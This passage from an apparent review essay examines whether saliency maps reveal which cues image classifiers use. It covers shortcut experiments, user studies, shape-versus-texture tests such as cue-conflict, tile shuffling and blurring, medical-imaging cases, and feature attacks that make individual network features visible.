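The second column shows that the normal network's maps of the dog photographs resembled the ideal tag map almost as closely as the shortcut network's did, and with the plain gradient they resembled it slightly more closely. This makes the success with the tag less impressive, because a developer who suspects that a network relies on the tag could find support for that suspicion in the maps of a network that ignores it. Guided backpropagation had the highest scores for detecting the tag but also the highest false-alarm scores, which fits its tendency to draw edges regardless of what the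 network has learned.

Part of the gap between tag and blur may come from SSIM. The ideal map for a small tag is nearly empty, and SSIM is higher when two images are empty in the same places, so any sparse map has an advantage. The ideal map for a blurred background covers a large area, so a sparse map matches it badly. This would also help explain the high scores of the normal networks.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. For the tag in hand X-rays, they were between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal. But at a score of 0.37, the two networks' maps differ quite a lot, though two normal networks trained from different random starts might differ as much. Either way, a user could not tell from a difference between maps that a hospital tag caused it.

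### Ratings from 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers with the help of explanations. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible shortcuts.

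Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, and others saw the results of TCAV, which tests how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has chosen. In the control condition, participants saw only the classifier's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal classifier, people not told | Normal classifier, people told | Shortcut classifier, people not told | Shortcut classifier, people told |
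|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The SmoothGrad maps seem to have had some effect. People who saw them gave the shortcut classifier a median rating of 3, one point below the normal classifier and one point below the rating from people who saw only predictions. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant was undecided about a classifier that should not be used. Knowing about the possible shortcuts did not lower the rating further. The median fell below the midpoint only among people who both knew about the shortcuts and saw TCAV results.

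Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and a low rating does not show that someone identified the right cue. Still, participants in this study knew what kind of fault to look for, which is the most favourable situation for saliency maps, and the maps did not lead them to reject the faulty classifier.

Background blur resembles a texture cue such as fur because it changes the fine detail of a whole region and has no outline of its own, but the region lies outside the object. A perfect map of a network that relies on background blur would have high values on the background, and a careful reader would notice that something was wrong. When maps don't reveal this reliance, the failure therefore lies in the attribution methods. A better method would not help with fur, because even a perfect map of a network that relies on fur has high values on the cat, where people expect them.

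### Networks with nothing else to rely on

In the tagged X-rays, the hand still shows the child's age, so the network can learn from both the bones and the tag. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues found this problem in an earlier dataset that paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds. A network trained on it reached high accuracy from either the animal or the background alone, so a correct map would not necessarily mark only the background.

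To remove the alternative, they scrambled the labels. They collected photographs of similar bird species and trained networks to tell two species apart. Before training, they kept each label with probability r and switched it to the other species otherwise. A classifier that uses only the bird can then expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the labels are random and the bird doesn't help predict them. The images with one of the new labels were then changed, for example by adding a watermark, and the others were left unchanged. A network with more than 95% accuracy must rely almost entirely on the change, because it couldn't reach that accuracy without it.

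Zhou and colleagues planted five changes of this kind: a watermark, a blur around the edge of the picture, a dimmed centre, a vertical stripe with shifted colours and a vertical stripe of random pixel noise. The watermark is a small object, like the hospital tag. The others alter the colour, brightness or fine detail of an area, so they are more like colour and texture cues.

They measured how much of a map's total attribution falls in the region where the change could occur:

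share = (sum of absolute map values inside the region) / (sum of absolute map values in the whole image)

If a network relies only on the change, close to 100% of a map's values should fall inside the changed region. Of 100 trained networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods consistently came close to 100%. The best, a version of SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, averaged 69% when the changed region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. Even this method placed almost a third of its values where the image contained no useful information about the label.

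The methods did not reliably do better when the changes were more visible. Zhou and colleagues varied the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels and the blur's strength from 2 to 10, for example, but only SHAP with the watermark improved consistently as the change became easier to see. Every network had to rely more on the change to become more accurate during training, but SHAP with the watermark was also the clearest case in which the share of attribution on the change rose with accuracy.

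The methods often detected reliance on a watermark more easily when the watermark was present than when its absence decided the answer. If every image of one species has a watermark, a network can recognise the other species by its lack of one, and a correct map would then highlight an ordinary-looking area. Zhou and colleagues suggest that networks may detect the watermark and predict the other class when it is missing. Texture raises a similar problem, since smooth skin can count against "cat" because it has no fur.

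They also tested values of r above 0.5, where the bird carries some information. For a nearly perfect classifier, the Shapley value then sets a lower limit of 1.5 − r on the share, or 70% for r = 0.8. Many of the maps fell below these limits. SHAP followed the expected decline for the watermark but not for the other changes, although it is designed to approximate Shapley values.

The share also has a weakness when the cue is on an object's surface. Zhou and colleagues note that any map scores 100% when the region covers the whole image. Similarly, if the cue is fur and the region is the cat, the share only measures how much of the map falls on the cat. On the earlier cat grid, the fur counter and the arrangement model both score 100%, although the arrangement model ignores fur.

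### Simulated pictures with known rules

In these experiments the network relies on a single planted feature. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested networks that combine several features. The pictures were 64 by 64 pixels, with a black background and up to three white objects at random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They controlled which pictures had which label, so that a network had to learn a particular rule.

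They used seven rules. In the simplest, the answer depends only on whether the large box is present, or only on the letter. In one of the complex rules, the answer depends on the large box when the small box is present, and on the letter when the small box is absent. They tested each network on new pictures of every combination of objects and confirmed that it had learned the intended rule.

They then measured the share of each map's values that fell on the objects that mattered and on those that did not. With the simple rules, most methods put more than half of the total on the right object on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. Results worsened when the pictures contained more objects, even though the rule stayed the same, because some of the attribution moved to objects the network did not use.

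With the complex rules, the averages fell for every method, and some maps gave about as much weight to the wrong objects as to the right ones. The worst results were lower still when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. They also show maps for all seven rules from integrated gradients, one of the better methods in their tests, and these highlight essentially every object in every picture. In one picture, the large box looks most important even for a network that uses only the letter. A person could not work out the rule from these maps.

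The simulation is artificial, but it makes the task easier than a real photograph would. Each cue is a separate object in its own place, unlike a cat's outline and fur, so a correct map could show which cues the network used.

### When a hypothesis helps

Many people who use saliency maps would accept these results and still defend the practice, because developers usually suspect a particular shortcut, choose images that contain it and check whether the map highlights it. Adebayo and colleagues themselves conclude that explanations can reveal a visible shortcut if the user knows about it in advance. They advise computing the map on images that contain the suspected signal, for the class associated with it.

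The user studies give this defence some support. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 of them. Of the 47 that compared saliency maps with no explanation, 55.3% found a benefit in at least one condition, 29.8% found a harmful effect and 70.2% found no effect, and many found more than one of these. The evidence for a benefit was most consistent when people had to find bugs or biases. In interviews, professional developers described using maps to form and test hypotheses about which features a model uses.

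Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a well-known experiment of this type, in which a classifier had learned to separate wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People trusted the classifier less after they saw explanations of its predictions. Snow is a surface cue like fur, but it lies beside the animal, so the explanations could mark it separately.

A map helps a developer choose between two hypotheses when they predict different maps. Suppose, with invented figures, that maps highlight a tag for 90 out of 100 networks that rely on it and for 20 out of 100 that don't. A developer who gives reliance on the tag a 50% chance, and then sees the tag highlighted, should raise that to about 82%. The false-alarm results suggest that the rate for networks that don't rely on the tag can be much higher. If it were 60 out of 100, the probability would rise only to 60%.

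The hypothesis that a model recognizes cats by their fur and the hypothesis that it uses their outline predict the same saliency map, with high values on the cat. A developer who suspects fur and a colleague who believes in the outline can therefore both take the same map as confirmation.

The similarity scores fail for the same reason. On the cat grid, we can treat the fur counter as the shortcut network and the arrangement model as the normal one. After rescaling, both models' maps exactly match an ideal map of the fur. The method therefore gets a perfect score for detecting the known cue, but also the highest possible false-alarm score. Measuring the maps more precisely would not change either score.

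Some texture hypotheses do predict a distinctive map. For example, a map with high values only on a cat's tail would support the suspicion that a classifier uses the tail's rings. The tail's shape could also explain such a map, but if the attribution method is accurate, the map can rule out a classifier that needs the cat's whole outline.

Having a hypothesis also creates risks. Müller reports that developers sometimes stopped looking for other bugs after a few examples seemed to show a problem. Maps also helped people more to establish that a model relied on an artefact than to rule this out. In one study in the review, people could not always tell from maps whether a model used the image itself or the captions printed on it, although captions have a clear location.

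Developers who suspect a particular artefact can also test for it more directly than with a map. As Zhou and colleagues point out, they can compare the model's predictions for the same image with and without the artefact. If they suspect fur, for example, they can smooth it away and see how far the score for "cat" falls. Saliency maps are attractive mainly because nobody can anticipate every artefact.

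## What shuffling, texture swaps and filtering revealed

Smoothing a cat's fur, turning the photograph grey or painting elephant skin over the cat leaves the animal in the same place in the image. A saliency map can look much the same after such a change, even though the classifier's answer may change. Much of the evidence about shape and texture therefore comes from altered images. The results conflict, partly because the alterations remove different features to different degrees.

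### The cat with elephant skin

In the best-known test of this kind, Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck. From these they made greyscale copies, solid black silhouettes and drawings that showed only edges. They also collected 48 texture images, mostly patches of skin or fur for animals and pictures of many copies side by side for manufactured objects. They kept only objects and textures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

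People and networks recognised almost all the photographs, greyscale copies and textures. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was even wider for the edge drawings. This might be because the networks need texture, or because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, networks trained on photographs do badly on any kind of picture they weren't trained on.

They therefore made 1,280 cue-conflict images, which look more like photographs. A style transfer program combined the content of an object photograph with the surface statistics of a texture image from another category. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then had a second and a half to click on one of the 16 categories. Participants were asked only which object they saw and were told there was no right or wrong answer.

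The most famous example is an image of a cat with elephant skin. A ResNet-50 gave an image of the skin alone a score of 81.4% for Indian elephant. It gave the cat with that skin 63.9% for Indian elephant, 26.4% for indri (a lemur) and 9.6% for black swan, leaving about 0.1% for all other classes, including every kind of cat.

The table shows how often people and networks chose the shape's category, out of all the answers that matched either cue.

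| Who classified the images | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Only ten of the study's 97 participants took part in this experiment, and the 95.9% figure leaves out every answer that matched neither cue. The Register's *Object-recognition AI*, a news article about the study, wrongly presents it as the average accuracy of all 97. Geirhos and colleagues also note that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

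Another experiment tested whether the ResNet-50 design itself prevents a network from using shape. It used photographs repainted in random painting styles, so their surface patterns no longer went with particular classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 had the right class among its top five answers for 92.9% of normal photographs, but for only 16.4% of the repainted ones. After training on repainted images, the same design reached 79.0% on them and 82.6% on normal photographs. BagNet-9, which can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, reached just 10.0% on repainted images after the same training, compared with 70.0% on normal photographs. So the repainting removed much of the local evidence, and training on repainted images led the ResNet-50 to use larger structures.

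Robert Geirhos suggested a reason for models' reliance on texture in an interview with The Register. A tyre pattern that appears only in pictures of cars may be easier to learn than the shape of a car, which is much bigger and changes with the viewpoint.

### Problems with cue-conflict images

The texture in these images fills the background as well as the object, and Wolff and Wolff found that masking or shrinking it changes the result a great deal. Critics have since found other problems.

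Burgert and colleagues argue that the texture half of a cue-conflict image contains more than texture. A boat painted with the "texture" of chairs also gets the chairs' colours and pieces of their contours. They also suspect that the human answers lean towards shape, because participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, so someone unsure whether a picture showed a cat or an elephant could compare it with both outlines.

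Kim and colleagues tested whether style transfer separates shape from texture. If it preserved an object's whole shape, the classes that networks recognise well by shape in cue-conflict images should also be the ones they recognise well from silhouettes. They found this match for edge drawings but not for silhouettes. Recognition of the textures also correlated with recognition of pure shapes, which suggests that some shape information leaks into the texture.

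Eighty-eight people were then asked to name the shape or the texture in such images. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. If people cannot agree on which texture a picture contains, their preference for its shape is weak evidence of how they weigh two clear cues.

The list of allowed answers also affects the measured shape bias. Suppose a network's top three answers are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order, and the image combines a cat's shape with a dog's texture. If the scoring allows only cat and dog, the network counts as having recognised the cat. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, restricting the list raised shape answers from 4% with all 1,000 classes to 20%, and texture answers from 21% to 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% for the full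 list and 40% for the restricted one, although the networks and images are the same.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 images in twenty categories. People recognise ten of these mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten mainly by texture, such as brain coral. Each cue has its own score. Agreement among people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, and convolutional networks correctly classified 46% of shape images and 63% of texture images. These networks can therefore use both cues when the cues are clear. The gap between the two scores is weak evidence of a preference for texture, because the two halves of the test use different classes.

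A higher shape bias also doesn't mean a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts. Doshi and colleagues compared networks on their paired images, in which the same 16 tiles form two different objects. Training on repainted photographs raised the shape bias considerably but barely improved performance on the pairs. Adversarial training and a method that keeps only the most active units in each layer had similar results. Across all 86 models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

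### Removing one cue at a time

Cue-conflict images measure preference. To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. They made four altered copies of each photograph:

- They shuffled a grid of 3 by 3 tiles to disrupt global shape.
- They shuffled a grid of 6 by 6 tiles to disrupt local shape as well.
- They smoothed the photograph with a bilateral filter to weaken texture. This filter averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, so fur becomes smooth but strong borders stay fairly sharp.
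- They converted the photograph to greyscale to remove colour.

Twenty people classified the same photographs, each seeing only one version of any picture. They chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and three of the networks kept.

| Change | Standard ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with newer training | CLIP transformer | People |
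|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 tiles shuffled | 83.2% | 94.3% | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| 6 by 6 tiles shuffled | 27.6% | 61.8% | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Texture smoothed | 79.5% | 86.7% | 94.9% | 97.9% |
| Colour removed | 92.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 99.9% |

The standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the original photographs correctly, about three quarters after smoothing, and only about a quarter after fine shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks mainly rely on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture.

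The drop from 83% to 28% shows that the standard network relies on something that survives in tiles about 75 pixels wide but not in tiles about 37 pixels wide. This could be a cat's ear, but it could also be texture, because fine shuffling can damage a coarse fur pattern just as it damages an ear. Even BagNet-33, which ignores arrangement, might lose much of its accuracy. Shuffling a 4 by 4 grid leaves a quarter of its patches without a seam between tiles, but shuffling a 6 by 6 grid leaves only about 2.5%, so nearly every patch would cover unrelated pieces of the photograph.

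The two networks in the first columns have the same architecture, but the one with newer training kept more than twice as much accuracy after fine shuffling, so reliance depends strongly on training. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from familiarity, because modern training often uses images with missing or rearranged parts. Newer training doesn't help every design equally, and an EfficientNet kept only 24.0% of its accuracy after fine shuffling.

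The same tests were repeated with ResNet-50s trained on other kinds of images. For everyday photographs, shuffling lowered accuracy the most. Four of the five medical datasets contain colour images, and removing the colour lowered accuracy substantially in most of those four. The fifth contains chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing had a moderate effect on images of stained tissue and blood cells but little effect on images of skin lesions or retinas.

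Smoothing greatly reduced performance on all five sets of aerial and satellite images. Removing colour also reduced performance, probably because colour correlates closely with land type. A saliency map that covers a whole field would be consistent with the model using either texture or colour.

### Matching the damage

Comparing accuracy losses between tests is only fair if each test removes a similar share of the cue it targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network relies equally on shape and texture, would lose 40 points of accuracy if either disappeared, and loses accuracy in proportion to how much of a cue is removed. If smoothing removes half of the texture and shuffling removes all of the shape, smoothing lowers accuracy by 20 points and shuffling by 40, so the network seems to rely twice as much on shape.

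Burgert and colleagues' own measures show that their filters differed in strength. The bilateral filter kept about 52% of the fine detail in the images, while 6 by 6 shuffling kept only 18% of the edge structure. The network's 80% retention after smoothing was therefore measured on images that still had about half their texture.

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) add that low-level measures such as edge scores can be poor guides to how much useful information a filter removes. Shifting an image five pixels sideways sharply lowers its edge scores, because the edges no longer line up with the original, but a cat in the image remains just as recognisable.

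They instead ask how much harder an alteration makes it to tell the categories apart. They describe each image by a long list of simple measurements, which record how strong patterns of various sizes are in 21 overlapping regions. Then they find the combination of these measurements that best separates the 16 categories in the clean photographs. In this fixed space, they calculate

J = (spread between the category averages) / (spread of images within each category)

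for the clean images and for each altered set. The Semantic Degradation Index, or SDI, is the share of J that the alteration destroys:

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(clean)

For example, if J is 4 for the clean photographs and 3 after blurring, the SDI is 0.25. Another distortion that lowers J to 3 does the same damage on this scale, so accuracy under the two distortions can be compared fairly.

Jiang and colleagues applied many strengths of Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels, and grid distortion, which bends the image unevenly. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from distortion. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

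Matching the damage explains only part of the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced both of the main filters in the earlier study. Their own results for one setting of each new filter, without any matching, show this:

| Network | Accuracy kept after blur | Accuracy kept after distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |
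| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |

Blurring hurt performance more in four of the five networks even before matching, and matching changed the order only for EfficientNet. Most of the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues therefore seems to come from the choice of filters. Measuring the effect of matching alone would require placing the bilateral filter and tile shuffling on the same SDI scale.

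The new filters also separate the cues differently. Burgert and colleagues measured how closely a filtered image's brightness gradients matched those of the original. The match was 0.86 after bilateral filtering but 0.58 after the same Gaussian blur that Jiang and colleagues used in the table. Blurring softens the tip of an ear along with the fur, so part of its effect may come from lost local shape. Grid distortion bends the ear but keeps it whole and next to the head, and it preserves about 81% of the fine detail. A network that recognises cats by small, sharp details such as ears and whiskers would therefore be hurt more by the blur than by the distortion, even if it relied little on fur.

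Jiang and colleagues fit the SDI's separation to the same 800 photographs that they use as the clean reference, with up to 512 components per image. With so many components and so few images, some of the separation probably reflects chance differences between these photographs, which any alteration would disturb. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, and Jiang and colleagues describe their conclusions as conditional on the filters, models, images and measurements they chose.

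### Why the results differ and what survives

The studies disagree partly because the cue-conflict test measures preference and the others measure reliance. The same network could label a cat with elephant skin an elephant and still recognise a cat whose texture has been smoothed away. The studies that measure reliance also use filters that remove different mixtures of cues, including details that one researcher might call texture and another local shape.

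Whether ordinary convolutional networks rely more on shape or on texture is therefore unsettled. The answer depends on the type of filter, its strength, and the definitions of shape and texture, and no experiment so far has held all of these constant.

Stronger evidence supports the conclusion that standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet can often do without the overall layout of an object. The ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after coarse shuffling, VGG-16 recognised most images that Brendel and Bethge had scrambled with texture synthesis, and a ResNet-50 did poorly on the pairs of Doshi and colleagues, which differ only in layout. The shuffling result alone would be weaker evidence, because a 75-pixel tile can still contain a whole cat's head.

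These networks also depend heavily on detail a few dozen pixels across, which fits the drops in accuracy from both fine shuffling and blurring. What we call this detail hardly matters for reading a heatmap, because it lies on the cat either way.

People tolerate these changes better than the standard ResNet-50, although the size of the difference depends on the test. The figures of 95.9% and 22.1% probably exaggerate it, given the background texture, the icons and the unclear images. Even without those problems, people kept 76% of their accuracy after fine shuffling, compared with 28% for the standard ResNet-50. Transformers also often tolerated these changes better than convolutional networks. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, five transformers kept an average of 83.6% of their accuracy after blurring, compared with 68.3% for the five convolutional networks.

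A drop in accuracy on altered images does not by itself prove that a network relied on the removed cue, because the images are also unfamiliar. Shuffled tiles have straight seams that photographs don't have, and a network may react to the seams rather than the lost shape. Smoothed textures and silhouettes also look unlike the photographs in ImageNet. Researchers can check for this by removing the same cue with two different filters, as Burgert and colleagues did, finding similar overall patterns. They can also apply an equally strange alteration that leaves the cue intact. A small drop is usually easier to interpret, because if a filter really removes a cue and the network still gets the answer right, it did not need that cue. Training a new network on the altered images removes the unfamiliarity, but it tests whether the remaining information is sufficient for some network, not whether the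 original network relied on the cue.

### Cases that pair a map with a test

The strongest evidence against using saliency maps to infer a network's cues would be a network with a reassuring, object-focused map whose response to altered images contradicts what the map suggested. The sculpture network of Fouhey and colleagues comes close. Its maps mostly covered the sculptures, but swapping outlines and shading showed that its judgement of flat surfaces depended mainly on shading. Several cases in medical imaging share some of these features.

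Race prediction from X-rays is the most thoroughly tested of them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. On chest X-rays, the networks reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient from a group than to one from outside it.

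The saliency maps did not explain how the networks predicted race, and Gichoya and colleagues call them "non-contributory" because no region consistently informed the predictions. Covering the regions that the maps highlighted lowered the AUC, but it remained at 0.67 or higher. In most cases, a network could predict race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole image. The evidence is apparently spread across nearly the whole image, so a map has no particular region to highlight.

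A high-pass filter removes gradual changes in brightness and keeps fine detail, and a low-pass filter does the reverse. Networks trained on high-pass filtered X-rays still predicted race well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays. Networks trained on low-pass filtered images also predicted race well, even when the images were badly degraded. Both the fine detail and the coarse structure therefore contain information about race.

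We can't tell from the filtering which of these the original network used, because a separate network was trained on each filtered set. A network trained on unfiltered X-rays could rely entirely on coarse structure even if fine detail alone would have been enough. This case also differs from the cat because the original maps were uninformative and gave no reason for reassurance.

In *Reading Race*, the 2021 preprint of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues took a network they had trained to detect disease on chest X-rays, froze everything except its last layer, and trained a new last layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86. The disease network's features therefore carried information about race, though its disease predictions may not have used it. If they did, a heatmap of that network might still look reassuring, with its highlights over the lungs, because the study's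 networks could also predict race to some degree from the lungs alone.

In another medical study, the saliency maps matched the results of removing parts of the image. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that classifiers predicted race from magnetic resonance images of the heart with very high accuracy. Their Grad-CAM maps were strongest outside the heart, for example in the fat under the skin and in image artefacts. Accuracy stayed high after the researchers removed the heart from the images, but was lower when they cropped the images tightly around it. The maps helped show where the classifiers found information about race, but not whether they used the thickness, brightness or texture of the fat.

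Other medical studies draw conclusions about cues from the maps alone. *Visual and lesion descriptor fusion using cross-attention for skin disease diagnosis* reports that its Grad-CAM maps show a focus on "lesion boundaries, pigmentation patterns, and textural abnormalities". These are shape, colour and texture cues, and all of them lie in the highlighted lesion. Because a Grad-CAM map has only one number per location, it could not have distinguished them. The smoothing and greyscale tests by Burgert and colleagues could separate these cues, but they used a different network and a different set of skin images.

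Laboratories stain tissue slides with two dyes before examining them, and the colours vary from one laboratory to another, so a classifier might learn a laboratory's colours instead of the signs of cancer. In *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma*, Ren, Li and Chen (2026) designed a network to suppress these colour differences. Its Grad-CAM maps highlight areas with crowded nuclei or disordered tissue, and they take this to mean that the network relies more on the form of the tissue than on the staining.

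But one of the two dyes binds to nuclei and turns them dark purple, so the areas with crowded nuclei are also the most purple, and a classifier that simply measured purple would highlight them too. Ren and colleagues provide better evidence by reporting stable performance on 500 images from another hospital, which suggests that the network tolerates some variation in colour. However, slides from another hospital differ in more than staining, and a network that relied on purple could tolerate moderate changes in shade. Recolouring the same slides and measuring the change in the network's answers would be a more direct test.

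Claims about where a network looks need less support than claims about which features it uses. *Deep transfer learning for breast cancer detection in underserved regions* reports that the Grad-CAM activation of a VGG-16 lay mainly inside the breast mass in 29 of 34 cases, and concludes that the network focuses on the lesion and not on surrounding tissue or imaging artefacts. The maps are reasonable evidence for this, within the limits of Grad-CAM, but they don't show whether the network used the mass's margin, brightness or internal texture.

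The table sets these cases side by side. "None" means that the study's argument does not use that kind of evidence.

| Model | What the map showed | What researchers changed | Result | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sculpture network (Fouhey and colleagues) | High values mostly on the sculpture | Outline and shading of rendered objects | Judgement of flat surfaces depended mostly on shading | Researchers replaced and retrained the last layers to draw the maps |
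| Race from chest X-rays (Gichoya and colleagues) | No consistent region | Fine detail or coarse structure removed before training | Prediction stayed good with either one | Which of the two the original network used |
| Race from heart scans (*An investigation into the causes of race bias*) | High values outside the heart | Heart removed, or image cropped to the heart | Accuracy stayed high without the heart and was lower with the crop | Which property of the fat and artefacts mattered |
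| ImageNet ResNet-50 (Burgert and colleagues) | None | Tiles shuffled, texture smoothed, colour removed | Kept 83% after coarse shuffling, 28% after fine shuffling, 80% after smoothing and 92% in grey | Whether the lost detail was texture or local shape |
| Aerial and satellite ResNet-50s (Burgert and colleagues) | None | The same changes | Large losses from smoothing, notable losses without colour | What maps of these networks would highlight |
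| Oral cancer classifier (Ren and colleagues) | High values on crowded nuclei and disordered tissue | None for the maps; separate tests on another hospital's slides | Stable performance on those slides | Whether the network used form or colour |
| Skin disease classifier (*Visual and lesion descriptor fusion*) | High values on the lesion | None | None | Whether it used border, colour or texture |
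| Breast mass classifier (*Deep transfer learning for breast cancer detection*) | High values mainly inside the mass in 29 of 34 cases | None | None | Which property of the mass it used |

The sculpture network is the only case with both a map that looked reassuring and a controlled change that revealed the cue, though the maps came from a slightly altered copy of the network. The X-ray and heart studies include both a map and a test, but their maps did not highlight the expected object. The other studies have only a map or only a test, so they can't show a test overturning what a map suggested.

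Computing maps for altered images does not automatically fill this gap. *Impact of Simulated Artifacts on the Classification Performance of Apical Views*, a study of heart ultrasound, compared Grad-CAM maps for clean frames with maps for frames that had motion blur, speckle noise or artificial shadows. The aim was to see whether the networks relied on meaningful anatomy and how the highlighted areas moved when the picture got worse. The comparison suits that aim, but motion blur weakens contours and texture together, so a change in the map or the accuracy would not show which of the two the network had been using.

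Agreement between maps and experts cannot replace such a test either. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, the regions experts identified aligned strongly with those the model highlighted in 74.7% of cases, and experts reported more trust after seeing the explanations in 86.7% of evaluations. The researchers caution that such agreement cannot prove that Grad-CAM reflects how the network decides, and they treat the maps as a sign of plausibility. An expert can classify a blood cell by the shape of its nucleus while the network uses the colour of the same nucleus.

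## Explanation methods that show which feature was used as well as where

Smoothing the fur in a photograph or turning the photograph grey tests one cue at a time, which the researcher has to choose in advance. Several groups have instead tried to develop explanations that show which internal feature of the network supplied the evidence, how fine the important detail is, or what size and form the important region has. The two toy models of the cat are useful for testing each method because an ordinary map cannot separate the fur counter, which counts fur cells anywhere, from the arrangement model, which needs the cat's layout and ignores the fur.

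### What people cannot learn from location alone

In his thesis, Fel hypothesizes that saliency maps fail in complex cases because they show only where a model looks, "leaving humans to guess the type of features" it responds to. The evidence comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which reports an experiment with 1,150 online participants. Participants saw photographs with a classifier's answers, and some also saw saliency maps. Everyone then predicted the classifier's answers for new photographs without maps, so the maps could help only by teaching people a rule that also applied to the new photographs.

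One classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After three training sessions, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. For photographs of leaves, which non-experts find hard to sort, the best methods improved the accuracy of people's predictions by about 13% in relative terms. No method helped with a set of ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had misclassified.

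Deletion scores did not predict which maps would help people, but people learned less from the maps when the regions highlighted for the two classes looked more alike. If the maps for two dog breeds both highlight the ears, a user still has to work out what about the ears matters. This fits Fel's hypothesis. But there were only three tasks, and the ImageNet task also had a higher share of errors than the others. The experiment did not test whether telling people which feature the model used would have helped.

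The husky result supports the reply to Fel that maps remain useful for finding cues outside the object, such as the snow. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) argues that an attribution method should reflect whatever a biased model uses, because this can help practitioners diagnose the bias. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that audits with explanation methods have repeatedly found hidden faults in accurate models. Fel accepts that maps are enough to find biases in simple settings.

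He also used maps to check a traffic light classifier, and found them reassuring for most colours because the highlighted areas contained information that makes sense to people. For white lights, the maps highlighted other places, and he could not tell what the classifier was using. Even the reassuring maps do not show whether the classifier used, for example, a lit red lamp's colour, its position among the other lamps, or both.

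### Strengthening one feature until it becomes visible

A feature attack changes an image's pixels to increase the activation of one internal feature. If the feature responds to stripes, stripes should appear or grow stronger. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) combined such images with heatmaps to identify what individual network features respond to.

They worked with the last list of features in a ResNet-50, just before the class scores. This network had gone through adversarial training, because in ordinary networks a feature attack often produces changes that people cannot see. For each class i, they ranked the 2,048 features by their average contribution to the class score:

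importance(i, j) = (average activation of feature j over images that the network assigns to class i) × w(i, j)

where w(i, j) is the weight that connects feature j to class i. They kept the five most important features per class. For each feature, they prepared the five images that activated it most, a heatmap for each image and a feature attack on each.

In one example, a feature responds to the ground. The photograph also contains water and sky, but they lie in different places, so the heatmap is enough to identify the ground. In another photograph, the heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires. The feature attack strengthens the wires but not the cougar, so the feature responds to wires. A heatmap cannot separate two things in the same highlighted area, such as a cat's fur and its outline.

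Feature attacks could distinguish the two toy models. Suppose the attack starts from a picture of the sofa with half of the cat in place. To raise the fur counter's score, it has to add fur, which can go in any cell. If the target is instead a smooth version of the arrangement model, the attack has to fill the missing cat positions, but it can use any surface. Real features are less clear-cut, and a person still has to look at the altered picture and decide whether the attack added fur, a contour or both.

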